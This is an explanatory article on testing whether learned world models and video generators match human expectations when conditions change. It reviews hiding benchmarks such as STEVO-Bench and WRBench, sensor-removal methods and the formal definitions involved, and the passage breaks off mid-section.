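# Testing whether a learned world model matches human understanding by changing the conditions

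## What the tests compare and how one is built

A predictor is a trained model that uses past observations, and often planned actions, to forecast what comes next. Engineers build predictors for robots, self-driving cars and video generation, usually as neural networks trained on large amounts of camera footage and other sensor recordings. A predictor can forecast such recordings well and still represent the recorded scene in a way no person would recognise. A perturbation test checks for that mismatch by changing one condition whose effect people can foresee, such as the lighting, and comparing the change in the predictor's forecast with the change people expect.

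A ball rolls along a straight track at 1 m/s. The lights go out when it is at the 1 m mark and come back on 2 seconds later. People expect to find the ball at 3 m. Predictor A also forecasts 3 m. Predictor B forecasts that the ball will reappear at 1 m and roll on from there, as if it had stopped while the lights were out. If the lights stay on, both predictors correctly forecast 3 m, so tests in a lit room can't distinguish them.

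### Terms, and a formal definition

The world state is everything that is true of the scene, whether or not any sensor records it. During the two dark seconds, the ball's position is part of the world state but missing from the camera image. An input channel, or modality, is one kind of input, such as camera, lidar (ranging by laser), sound, touch or text. The latent state is the predictor's internal representation, from which it computes its forecasts. In the usual arrangement, which Oh (2026) describes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, an encoder compresses the observations, often from several channels at once, into a latent state. A dynamics model steps that state forward in time, and a decoder turns the result into predicted observations. A running summary of the past lets things that have dropped out of view still influence the forecast.

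Here, "world model" means the part of a predictor that represents the state of the world and how it changes, as distinct from what the sensors show. Many researchers use the phrase for the whole predictor, and the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, offer a definition that an experimenter can check. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is a real living room, and the camera is an observation function $\alpha$ that turns the room into an input $X$. The network computes its output in two stages, $f_1$ from the input to the latent state $Z$ and $f_2$ from $Z$ to the output $Y$. Now let $M$ be something much simpler than the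 room: the robot's place on a floor plan. The network contains the world model $M$ if there is a readout function $g$ such that, for every state $w$ of the world,

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi$ is the function that takes the real room to the plan. Reading the latent state through $g$ gives the same answer as walking into the room and marking the robot's position. In practice the equality only has to hold approximately.

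Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. Otherwise $g$ could do all the computation itself, and any network whose input carried enough information would qualify. Human understanding enters the mathematics through $\varphi$, which often counts as simple if a human labeller could compute it.

Li and colleagues add conditions that rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute $M$ directly from the raw input. This condition matters for sensor data because, by a theorem of Takens, a window of $2n+1$ successive readings from a single sensor will usually contain a smoothly distorted copy of an $n$-dimensional system's full state. Finding such a copy inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the network learned it. The model is "emergent" if no simple function can compute $M$ from the output either.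 It is "causal" if $M$ governs some aspect of the output, which experimenters check by overwriting the latent state. In a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, one neuron tracked the writer's mood. The network produced negative text when that neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one.

The definition covers only states and leaves the effects of actions to later work, so it captures half of what a predictor needs. Under this definition, a predictor can also be accurate without having a world model. For example, a lookup table of move sequences can predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly.

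### Three senses of a match

"Matches human understanding" could mean that the predictor makes the same forecasts as people, represents the same facts internally, or changes its forecasts as people do when conditions change. In practice, a predictor can match people in one of these ways but not another. Predictors A and B both make the same forecasts as people on every lit trial.

A system can also encode a fact that is missing from its predictions. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that predicts in latent space, on scenes in which a box closes over a ball. A linear readout from the encoder could recover what was in the box for the next 3.5 seconds. The same kind of readout, applied to the predictor's output for the hidden region, found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

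*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) found a related split in a larger version of the same model. A linear classifier on the model's internal features told physically possible events from impossible ones 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the features held a little physical information. The researchers then rendered a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening, and had it either stop at platform height or fall through. Stopping is expected over the platform and impossible over the opening. The model's prediction error, which researchers often read as its "surprise", was higher for stopping than for falling through in both cases. The error followed the sphere's motion, regardless of whether anything was there to hold it up.

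Perturbation tests examine the response. This is practical because a tester can measure the response without access to the latent state.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have been

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The first is observation, written $P(y \mid x)$, which concerns what one thing indicates about another, such as how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss. Sales records can answer this. The second is intervention, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, which concerns what happens when someone sets a variable from outside rather than just observing its value. An example is what happens if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste. Sales records alone cannot answer this, because past price rises came about under other market conditions.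 The third is the counterfactual, which concerns how a case that has already happened would have turned out under different conditions. For example, if Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary, we can ask what he would be earning had he finished.

A light switch illustrates the difference between observing and intervening. In recorded footage, rooms probably go dark mostly at night or after everyone has left, so darkness and stillness occur together. A model could learn that association and predict a still room whenever the image turns black. The error shows only when a tester breaks the association by switching off the light while a ball is rolling.

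A counterfactual is easily confused with a prediction under a different action. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) consider a car that approached an intersection just before a red car came out of a side street, and ask what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The standard method gives the predictor the history $H$ up to that point and the alternative action $a'$, and samples from $p(Y \mid H, a')$. This is an interventional prediction. The history contains no sign of the red car, so the generated video may leave it out. The true counterfactual is $p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^+)$, where $F^+$ is the footage of what actually happened next. Nobody can record the alternative on a real road, but a tester can rerun the same world with the other action in a simulator. Most perturbation tests ask for interventional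 predictions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened cannot answer counterfactual questions without help.

### The five parts

A perturbation test needs a base case, a single change, a reference expectation fixed in advance, a check that the change took effect, and a comparison. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) presents STEVO-Bench, a benchmark for video generators that has most of these components. Each of its 225 tasks starts a process, such as water pouring into a glass, and then interrupts the view.

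The base case shows the same process in full view. Without it, a failure in the dark might only mean that the generator cannot show water being poured at all.

Each STEVO-Bench test makes a single change: turning off the light, putting up an obstacle such as a piece of cardboard, or turning the camera away. Hristov and colleagues found that altering colours changed the prediction error of several models even when the simulated physical state stayed the same, so a test that alters appearance and physics together cannot show which one affected the model. *LeWorldModel* (2026) separates them with three versions of each run: one untouched, one in which an object abruptly changes colour, and one in which objects jump to a new place. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) pins an image's corners in place when it shifts an object, because the shift could otherwise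 look like a moving camera. Where the change is made also matters, because switching off the lights and blanking the camera channel need not produce the same forecast. With the lights off, a working camera delivers black frames. Blanking the channel is an ablation, the removal of an input or internal component to find out what depends on it. Either change may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

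The reference expectation is the human prediction for the changed condition. The tester writes it down before running the model, because a fluent video is persuasive once seen. *World Observer* (2026) objects that a judge who rates whether a reappearance "looks natural" cannot verify where the object went while out of view. In STEVO-Bench, the judge is an AI model that must write out the expected direction of change before assessing the clip. This is better than rating naturalness, but a direction such as "more water" is much less specific than a quantity such as "3 m". *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) is stricter, using registered criteria and a reference trajectory from a simulator.

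Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured what people expect of hidden objects. In *Drift-diffusion explains response variability and capacity for tracking objects*, participants watched a ball move at a constant 2, 4 or 6 cm/s and pass behind a rectangle, then pressed a key when they judged that it had reached a marked line. Their answers varied, so the expectation is a distribution of times. Expectations can also be biased. In *The effect of eccentricity on visual motion prediction in peripheral vision*, participants responded later when the target was hidden than when it was visible. Because human expectations can differ from the physical outcome, a tester should record both and state which one the model is scored against.

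The test also has to check that the change happened. Ma and colleagues keep only clips in which the object was fully out of view for a sustained time while the process was under way. Google's Veo 3 hid the scene as instructed in 81.6% of tasks, but the open-source CogVideoX 1.5 did so in only 22.2%, so most of its clips would have tested nothing. Dropping such clips means that each generator is tested on a different subset of the tasks.

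### Level and change

For the comparison, let $p_c$ be the predictor's probability distribution over outcomes under condition $c$, and $q_c$ the distribution people expect. The level gap is the distance between them,

$$L(c) = D(p_c, q_c).$$

For a ball on a track a natural choice of $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other, since it comes out in metres. Write 0 for the base case, and $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$ for the mean positions the predictor forecasts and people expect. The change gap is then

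$$R(c) = \left|\,[\mu_p(c) - \mu_p(0)] - [\mu_q(c) - \mu_q(0)]\,\right|.$$

Suppose everyone expects exactly 3 m, lit or dark, and add a predictor C that always places the ball 0.2 m short.

| Predictor | Forecast, lights on | Forecast, lights out | Level gap in the dark | Change gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 m | 3 m | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 m | 1 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| C | 2.8 m | 2.8 m | 0.2 m | 0 |

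The level gap alone would charge C's error to the darkness, which has nothing to do with it.

The opposite mistake, missing a real error, is more dangerous. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a model that moves an object left whenever the real one moves right. If pushes in both directions are equally common, the predicted and real positions have identical distributions across all trials, so comparing averages cannot detect the error. Multiplying each outcome by the push that produced it before averaging reveals the flipped sign. If the real outcome responds to the push with strength $\beta$ and the predicted one with strength $\hat\beta$, the resulting penalty is proportional to $(\beta - \hat\beta)^2$. It therefore applies whether a model ignores the push, overreacts to it, or gets its direction wrong. Adding this penalty in training raised the correlation between robot success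 rates inside one model and on a real robot arm from 0.47 to 0.79.

Some studies report a correlation between predicted and real effects instead. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) tried eight actions from each of 200 saved states and found correlations of 0.81 on one robot task and 0.84 on another. However, correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that predicted every effect at half its real size could still score 1.

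One weakness of the ball example is that the expected change is zero, so a predictor that applied "things keep rolling" to everything would pass. A companion trial, with a wall across the track at the 2 m mark before the lights go out, would catch such a predictor.

### When darkness changes the world

Turning off the lights does not affect a rolling ball, but it stops a solar panel under the same lamps from producing current. A predictor that treated the lighting as irrelevant, as A rightly did for the ball, would wrongly predict that the battery keeps charging. People also walk more slowly in dim light. In *Lighting and perceptual cues*, an experiment on gait, older adults walked at 110 cm/s on average under ambient light and 101 cm/s by night lights alone, a difference of about 18 cm after two seconds. A 2025 review, *Effect of peripheral field loss on gait performance*, reports that low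 light generally reduced walking speed in all participants.

So the tester has to decide in each case whether the switch changes only the view or also the scene, and set the expectation accordingly. Ma and colleagues assume that events continue whether or not they are observed. That assumption is safe for melting ice, but one of their six categories is the expected behaviour of people and animals, and someone pouring water may well stop when the lights go out.

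## Experiments that hide the scene: lights off, screens and a camera that looks away

A burning match keeps getting shorter when a piece of cardboard hides it. People expect melting ice and pouring water to continue out of sight too, so a tester can hide such an event partway through, uncover it, and check whether it progressed in the meantime. Most recent experiments of this kind test video generators, which take a starting image plus a text description or a camera path and produce the frames that follow. The camera keeps working throughout and only the event is hidden, unlike when a sensor is lost.

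### How STEVO-Bench hides an event

Ma and colleagues published STEVO-Bench in March 2026. Its 225 tasks cover six kinds of event: continuous processes (a lit fuse), simple motion (a tennis ball just released), changes in how objects relate (an empty bowl in heavy rain), transformations (a wine glass falling off a table), cause and effect (a hand opening a sprinkler valve), and the expected behaviour of people and animals (a silkworm eating a leaf).

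Every task consists of a starting image and two instructions, one that starts an event and one that hides it midway. General-purpose generators receive the second instruction in words, for example that the room lights switch off while the wine glass is falling, or that someone holds up cardboard in front of the camera. The obstacle then goes away and the object comes back into view. Camera-controlled generators instead receive a path for the camera, such as 30 steps to the right and 30 steps back.

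Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then judges the clips, starting with two control checks. The first is whether the event started. If a finger is supposed to tip over a domino, for example, the domino has to tilt, so a tipping motion in mid-air fails. The second is whether the view was really blocked before the event finished.

Clips that pass go on to three further checks:

- **Progress:** did the event move on during the hidden interval?
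- **Physical plausibility:** does anything impossible happen, such as two solid objects merging or smoke sinking?
- **Coherence:** does the clip look like one continuous recording, with no object vanishing, teleporting or changing identity?

Gemini answers each of these questions three times. The progress question requires a yes all three times, while the majority answer decides the other two. A clip succeeds only if it passes every check.

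| Generator | View hidden | Event started | Progress | Physics | Coherence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 81.6% | 88.0% | 17.4% | 82.6% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.4% | 80.4% | 13.1% | 85.5% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| WAN 2.2 | 46.2% | 76.5% | 7.7% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 0.9% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.2% | 81.0% | 4.1% | 42.1% | 59.1% | 0.9% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 22.2% | 75.5% | 1.4% | 68.5% | 67.1% | 0.5% |
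| Genie 3 (camera) | 84.7% | 78.6% | 2.9% | 15.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| HY-WorldPlay (camera) | 55.4% | 64.9% | 0% | 72.2% | 88.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-World (camera) | 35.6% | 67.8% | 3.4% | 40.7% | 76.3% | 0% |
| GEN3C (camera) | 90.6% | 57.6% | 0% | 30.6% | 82.4% | 0% |

The progress column matters most because a frozen scene can pass the other two checks. The judge is told not to count a missing change as a physical violation, and a scene in which nothing happens is very coherent. HY-WorldPlay has the best coherence score in the table but never moved a hidden event forward. Most clips from Google DeepMind's Genie 3 instead broke physical rules or lost coherence.

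Events mostly stopped or went back to the start when they were hidden. Ma and colleagues show a Veo 3 clip in which a cereal box passes in front of a cup being filled. The cup disappears and then comes back empty. In another, an air mattress with an open valve stops deflating when the lights go off. In a third, a rectangular sponge hidden by cardboard is round when the cardboard lifts.

### Is the hiding to blame?

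Veo 3 can show the mattress deflating when the lights stay on. The progress rate was 84.6% with the event in full view and 17.4% with the view blocked, while full success fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. People would expect no fall, so the change gap in progress is about 67 percentage points. The two progress rates measure slightly different things, because in full view there is no hidden interval during which the event has to continue. Even so, a gap this large is the best evidence in these benchmarks that hiding an event causes it to stop.

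Ma and colleagues describe the 12.4% success rate as an average over Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, but their main results give these models 8.7% and 8.1%. They don't explain the difference. Most likely, the main results count a clip with a failed control as a failure, while the comparison leaves such clips out. Veo 3's progress, physics and coherence percentages all fit 161 remaining clips. Twenty successes would be 12.4% of those clips and about 9% of all 225 tasks. Sora 2 Pro's figures also fit this explanation. It doesn't account for the 17.4%, which is Veo 3's progress rate rather than the two-model average, which would be 15.3%.

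A generator might also treat "the lights switch off" as a cue that the event is over. In ordinary footage, people usually turn off the lights when they have finished what they were doing, and a generator that had learned this would stop the mattress without having lost track of it. Cardboard suggests an ending much less, and a turning camera less still. Events stopped in those clips too, so the cue can't be the whole explanation. It could still explain much of the result for darkness, but nobody can tell how much, because Ma and colleagues don't report darkness, cardboard and curtains separately.

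The length of the instructions is another possible cause. In the hidden version, the generator has to start an event, cover it and uncover it within one short clip, rather than just start it and let it run. STEVO-Bench has no condition in which a curtain drops next to the event without covering it, which would make the instructions equally long but keep the event in view.

### The clips that drop out

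Dropping clips with failed controls leaves a different sample for each generator, and for camera-controlled models it leaves too many frozen scenes. When Genie 3 or LingBot-World continued an event, the camera tended to stay where it was, so the clip failed the hiding check and was dropped. For example, Genie 3 kept a launching rocket in frame despite a command to turn the camera right. LingBot-World's percentages are consistent with a total of 59 remaining clips, which would make its 3.4% progress rate just two clips.

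The models failed the test, which requires them to turn the camera away and keep the event going at the same time. But a score of zero here is weak evidence that they can't continue an event.

### How far to trust the judge

Ma and colleagues had three paid annotators label 180 of the clips to compare Gemini with people. On progress, Gemini agreed with an individual annotator 79.5% of the time, more often than the annotators agreed with each other (74.7%). On coherence, Gemini agreed with an individual annotator 86.0% of the time, less often than the annotators agreed with each other (91.1%).

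When nearly every clip fails, raw agreement overstates how well a judge does, because one that always answered "no" would agree with people most of the time. Ma and colleagues therefore also averaged two agreement rates, one for the clips a person had passed and one for the clips that person had failed. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. For progress, Gemini scored 0.644 and the annotators scored 0.623 against each other.

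The AI judge is roughly as good as a person, but people are not very good at this task. They disagreed about how flat a mattress has to be to count as deflated, and how dark a room has to be for the lights to count as off. That much noise makes the difference between Veo 3's 8.7% and Sora 2 Pro's 8.1% meaningless, but the fall from 84.6% to 17.4% is far too large for noise to explain.

The coherence check may fail correct clips, and more annotators wouldn't fix this. One item on the judge's checklist fails a clip if the main object's state jumps with no visible transition, and the example given is an intact ice cube that is suddenly fully melted. Ice that melts behind a curtain looks exactly like that when the curtain lifts, so a judge that applied the item literally would fail the clip. This may lower the scores in the success column but cannot affect the progress column, which is one more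 reason to prefer the progress column.

### WRBench and the camera that comes back

A cat is on the bedroom floor and jumps towards the bed. The camera turns away, then turns back, and the cat is on the floor. Perhaps the generator stopped the jump while the cat was out of sight. But perhaps the camera never really turned away, or the cat never jumped in the first place. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, built a benchmark called WRBench to keep such cases apart. It puts each clip through a chain of six checks:

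1. If the generator accepts a camera path, did the camera follow it?
2. If the generator accepts only text, did the camera at least turn the right way?
3. Are the frames intact, without cuts or collapsing objects?
4. While the target is in view, are its position and state right?
5. Did the target leave the view and return clearly enough to judge?
6. If it did, are its position and state right on return?

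Lu and colleagues ran 23 generators and collected 9,600 videos. Only 2,073 of them, about a fifth, got as far as the sixth check.

How often a generator brought a hidden target back depended mostly on how much recorded material it received. Kling v2.6 and Hailuo 2.3, which receive only an image and a text prompt, made some of the best-looking clips but brought the target back in just 3% and 6% of their clips because their cameras barely moved. GEN3C, which keeps a three-dimensional record of footage it has already received, brought it back in 73%.

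Models that brought the target back into view did not necessarily show it in the correct state. GEN3C scored 0.640 for the target's state on return, and the other generators with many returns scored between 0.60 and 0.67, except HyDRA, which scored 0.445. That was the lowest score of any model, although HyDRA followed the requested camera path most accurately. Reversing the direction of the camera's turn raised the share of returns from 13% to 40% but changed the returned-state score by less than 0.01.

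An AI judge answers yes-or-no questions about each clip, and the score is the average probability it gives to the desired answers. If the judge couldn't tell either way, the score would be 0.5. A score of 0.64 therefore doesn't mean that 64% of the clips were right. Even events that involved neither a move nor a change of state scored only 0.618 on return.

Comparisons between conditions within the benchmark are more informative than the absolute scores. Lu and colleagues crossed 25 kinds of scene with four kinds of event, in which the target moves, changes in place, does both or does neither. Adding a move raised the returned-state score by 0.038 on average. Adding a change in place, such as folding a blanket or tipping something over, lowered it by 0.068. In one clip, a cup that someone had knocked over reappeared upright. The researchers suggest that a move gives the generator a new location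 to track, whereas a change in place gives it nothing comparable. They did not test this explanation directly.

Lu and colleagues conclude more broadly that when a target comes back into view, generators continue from the state it was in when it left. WRBench's results are consistent with that but can't establish it alone, because the benchmark has no full-view comparison like the one in STEVO-Bench. GEN3C scored lower for the target's state while it was in view (0.558) than after it returned (0.640). The first average covers all of its clips and the second only those with a clear return, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of hiding the target. Lu and colleagues also call visible quality a weak guide to what happens on return, but the correlations they report across the 23 models, 0.60 to 0.79, are not that weak.

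### Do bigger models do better?

Lu and colleagues tested two pairs of models that differed mainly in size, all camera-controlled versions of the open generator Wan. In both pairs, the larger model brought the target back more often but had a lower returned-state score. In Wan 2.1, the score fell from 0.66 with 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 with 14 billion. In Wan 2.2, it fell from 0.664 with 5 billion parameters to 0.649 in a version that uses 14 billion at a time.

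That is decent evidence that size alone doesn't fix the problem, but poor evidence that size makes it worse. LingBot-World's 30 judgeable returns made up 6.0% of its clips, which implies about 500 clips in total. If the Wan 2.1 models made as many, their two averages are based on roughly 69 and 91 clips. The two sets also differ because the larger model brought back targets that the smaller one never did, and those extra cases may be harder. A fair comparison would use only the tasks in which both models brought the target back.

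WRBench's judging is fairly reliable at this final step. Lu and colleagues collected 2,547 verdicts from people who compared two videos on one check at a time. Agreement between people on the returned state was 0.937 after correcting for chance. The AI judge's score differences had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human preferences, and the judge picked the opposite video in 8 of 136 pairs. The judge was less reliable for events in plain view, where the correlation for the target's state was 0.484.

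### MemoBench and the camera that never left

STEVO-Bench and WRBench only describe the correct outcome, whereas *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes 360 reference clips that show what happened while the camera was turned away. Of these, 196 come from a game engine and 164 are real footage of 30 processes, such as pouring powder.

They tested ten generators. For their main measure, the Object Reappearance Score, software searches for the target in every frame after the camera returns. The score is the share of those frames in which the software finds the target, multiplied by its average confidence. HY-WorldPlay scored highest at 0.582, and LingBot-World scored 0.381.

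LTX-Video scored 0.330, placing third or fourth, because it hardly moved the camera. The object never left the frame, so the software kept detecting it. The lack of camera movement also gave LTX-Video the highest scores for motion smoothness, object consistency and depth consistency. MemoBench scores camera movement separately, so a careful reader can spot this, but it has no rule like STEVO-Bench's, which counts a clip only if the view was actually blocked.

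The reappearance score also does not measure whether the hidden process continued, because an ice cube that comes back unmelted is at least as easy to find as one that has half melted. In a second set of measurements, which comes closer to testing this, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered yes-or-no questions about each clip, including whether the object kept its identity, path and state while out of view. LTX-Video again scored highest, with 57.0 out of 100. HY-WorldPlay, which did turn its camera, scored 55.6.

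Chen and colleagues report that people agreed with the AI judge's answers 92.9% of the time on the reference recordings. This figure doesn't cover generated clips, which contain warped objects and half-finished events and are much harder to judge.

A recording shows where a hidden object should be, which offers a way around the objection in *World Observer* that an AI judge can't verify where the object went. MemoBench makes only limited use of its recordings. It compares generated and recorded frames pixel by pixel, so a camera that drifts by a few degrees would lower the score even if every object were in the right place.

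### Newer models, and a result that doesn't fit

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine generators in October 2026, including several newer than STEVO-Bench. It used 200 tasks about things that should stay the same and 60 about events that should continue.

HY-WorldPlay came first on all seven measures of keeping things the same but scored 0.294 out of 1 on events. It also scored zero for progress in STEVO-Bench and came first for reappearance in MemoBench. These results make it the clearest case of a generator that preserves a scene well but fails to show events unfolding in it.

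HY-WorldPlay's event score was low because the model failed to start most events, and hiding them had little to do with it. A clip gets zero if the event never starts, and HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7% of them. Dividing its score of 0.294 by 0.317 gives about 0.93, so once an event had started, nearly all the answers about how it continued were right.

LingBot-World's results are harder to explain. It scored 0.808 on events, the best of the nine, but made progress in just 3.4% of its surviving clips in STEVO-Bench, and neither paper accounts for the difference.

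The scoring rules probably explain some of it. STEVO-Bench discards a clip if the view is never blocked or the event finishes before it is. WorldMemBench's event score requires only that the event visibly starts before the camera is due to leave, so the whole event could happen in view. That may well have happened with LingBot-World, which was among the worst models in WRBench at turning the camera and whose targets left the view and returned in only 6% of clips.

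But a camera that doesn't move doesn't seem to be the full explanation. LingBot-World-v2 ranked second of the nine models at following camera rotations, and still scored 0.696 on events. Either the newer generators are better at continuing hidden events, or the tasks are easier, or both. Running STEVO-Bench's hiding check on WorldMemBench's clips would do much to show which.

WorldMemBench uses another AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, as its judge. Over 50 clips, the judge's event scores had a rank correlation of 0.732 with human scores, which is good enough to distinguish a score of 0.8 from 0.3 but not 0.70 from 0.71.

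Turning the camera away and back only once is also a lenient test. When Zhou and colleagues did it three times, the average score for an object's appearance fell by 0.229 between the first return and the third. The generators build each new stretch of video on the stretches before it, so early mistakes carry forward.

*SceneMemBench* (2026) also covers recent systems, including Genie 3 and LingBot-World v2, but it tests whether a generator can recover a scene it has already shown, from the same or a new viewpoint, so a generator that froze the scene while it was out of view would do well. Its AI judge agreed less with people on some new-viewpoint tasks. None of these later benchmarks includes a successor to Veo 3 or Sora 2 Pro, so the STEVO-Bench figures are still the best available for closed general-purpose generators.

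### Computing what the camera can't see

Ma and colleagues attribute much of the freezing to the training data. To get footage with varied camera paths, developers render static three-dimensional scenes and move a virtual camera through them. Only the camera moves in such footage, so a model trained on it may learn that scenes stay still when the camera moves. For general-purpose generators, they suspect the architecture, because frames of blank cardboard give the network no information about the event behind it. They did not retrain a model to test either idea.

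Adding a memory, the obvious remedy, seems to make things worse on its own. Ma and colleagues tried VMem, a generator that stores earlier views and retrieves them when the camera returns. It reproduced the first frame almost exactly, including the ball that should have rolled away while the camera was turned.

LiveWorld, a system by Zicheng Duan and colleagues, goes further. It stores the static background in a spatial memory and uses a separate component to keep updating people and objects while they are out of view. When the camera returns, it shows the updated scene, so the generator doesn't have to infer from the last frame what has happened since. A robot with this ability could work out that a kettle has boiled while out of view, as well as recall where it was.

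Lu and colleagues describe an ablation in which LiveWorld's developers removed the component that advances events. Removing it ruined the foreground objects but left the background geometry intact. So the foreground objects depend on this component, and memory of the background can't replace it.

LiveWorld's results were less favorable in WRBench, an outside test. It brought the target back in 39.6% of clips, more than any other generator that works out the new view without source footage or a stored three-dimensional record. But its returned-state score was 0.600, slightly below the 0.621 and 0.657 of the two Wan 2.1 models. Lu and colleagues also report that it returned a subject in duplicate. The score comparison has the same weakness as the one between model sizes, because LiveWorld's average covers many more returns. Still, it provides no evidence that advancing the hidden state separately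 produced more accurate endings.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which objects to advance and how. *World Observer* points out that this requires an explicit model of each entity in the scene. Its own approach is to generate a panoramic video of the whole surroundings and treat the camera's picture as a window onto it. The cat on the floor then stays in the panorama even when the camera faces the wall. This solves the problem of a camera that turns away, but it would not help with a cat inside a closed cupboard.

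An easier step is to give a generator better access to its own history. Zhou and colleagues took LingBot-World-v2 and changed only which earlier frames it could use. The model did better with recent frames plus older ones showing the relevant part of the scene than with the complete history. Its score for an event's final state rose from 0.592 to 0.675, and generation took about a fifth less time.

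Training may matter more than any of this. Xie and Alanwar's readout stopped detecting the hidden ball in V-JEPA 2's predictions almost at once, though they found that a faint trace of it remained. They then tested versions of the model trained on their own rendered scenes with parts of the video masked out. With these versions, the readout found the hidden ball in 75% to 100% of scenes at every time point they checked. The masks in training resembled those in the test, so the result doesn't carry over to real footage, but it does show that a network of this type can keep a hidden object in its predictions when its training rewards that.

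## Experiments that remove or corrupt an input channel

A tester can remove the camera or fill its signal with noise, instead of hiding part of the scene, to find out which input channels a predictor's forecasts depend on.

### What people expect when a sensor fails

Suppose a car has a camera and a lidar, and the camera fails. Lidar doesn't measure colour, so people would expect the car's software to report the traffic light's colour as unknown. But lidar still measures the distance to the car in front, so they would expect the distance estimate to stay about the same and become somewhat less certain.

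Let the camera put the distance at $x_c$ with error variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the lidar at $x_l$ with error variance $\sigma_l^2$. If the errors are independent, the most accurate estimate weights each reading by its reliability, the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_c/\sigma_c^2 + x_l/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_l^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_l^2}.$$

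If each sensor has a typical error of 10 cm, the combined estimate has a typical error of 7 cm. Removing the camera raises that error to 10 cm but leaves the average estimate unchanged. The change gap compares only mean forecasts, so it would be zero for a predictor whose forecasts stayed just as confident without the camera. A tester who removes a channel also has to compare the spread of the forecasts.

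Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe this weighting as the rule the human brain follows, and they measured how closely AI models follow it. They gave six vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, an image and a conflicting sentence that stated a range for the same quantity. All six gave more weight to whichever source was more reliable, but the weights shifted by only 11% to 82% of the ideal amount. Between 39% and 78% of answers copied the midpoint of the stated range exactly instead of blending the two sources, so a model that seemed to give the image a weight of 0.3 was often copying the text on most trials and reading the image on the rest.

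### Ways to take a channel away

A trained network usually needs a number in every input slot, so a tester has to put something in place of the missing signal. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) catalogues the usual substitutes, including zeros, averages and several kinds of random draw. For the car's camera, the choices look like this:

| Method | What arrives instead of the camera image | Main problem |
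|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A black frame | Black also means night, or a covered lens |
| Average | The same grey blur every time | It resembles no real image |
| Another example | A sharp picture of a different road | It contradicts the lidar |
| Conditional draw | A picture that fits the lidar reading | It puts back whatever the lidar implies |
| Learned marker | A code for "no image" | It works only if training included it |
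| Retraining | Nothing, because a new model never had a camera | The result describes a different model |
| Unplugging | Black, noise, an error code or the last frame, frozen | The result depends on the hardware |

These methods can produce different results for the same model. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour in a brain scan that an image classifier had correctly labelled "tumor". The label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Other scans also shifted towards "healthy", even when the researchers did not black out the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. Anyone using this test to find out what the classifier relied on would have concluded that the irrelevant patches mattered.

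Researchers call this drift missingness bias. They measure it by comparing how often the model gives each answer on whole inputs and on blanked ones. A shift isn't always bias, because the answers should change if the blanks cover the evidence.

Removed parts of a medical image are hard to fill neutrally, because an empty region can be a clinical finding. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tried the pixel-by-pixel average of healthy training images, as well as the usual grey values. The average keeps the image realistic, but it makes the removed region look healthy rather than missing.

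One remedy is to train or retrain the model on inputs with gaps, and another is to build in a special marker for missing parts. Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that takes much less compute. They leave the model unchanged and add a small linear correction to its outputs, trained so that the answer on a blanked input matches the model's answer on the full one. This often worked as well as retraining or better. The correction can't recover lost information because it uses only the model's outputs. If the whole image is blank, those outputs are always the same, so the correction can at best give each answer's overall frequency, which is roughly what a sensible person would do.

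### Reliance, and two sensors with the same signal

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines a model's reliance on an input as the change in its loss when a new random draw replaces that input. The definition extends to any replacement and any group of channels $S$:

$$\Delta_S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X_{\setminus S}, \tilde{X}_S), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the predictor, $X$ its inputs, $Y$ the outcome and $\ell$ the loss. $\tilde{X}_S$ is what the tester substitutes for the removed channels $S$, and $X_{\setminus S}$ is the remaining channels.

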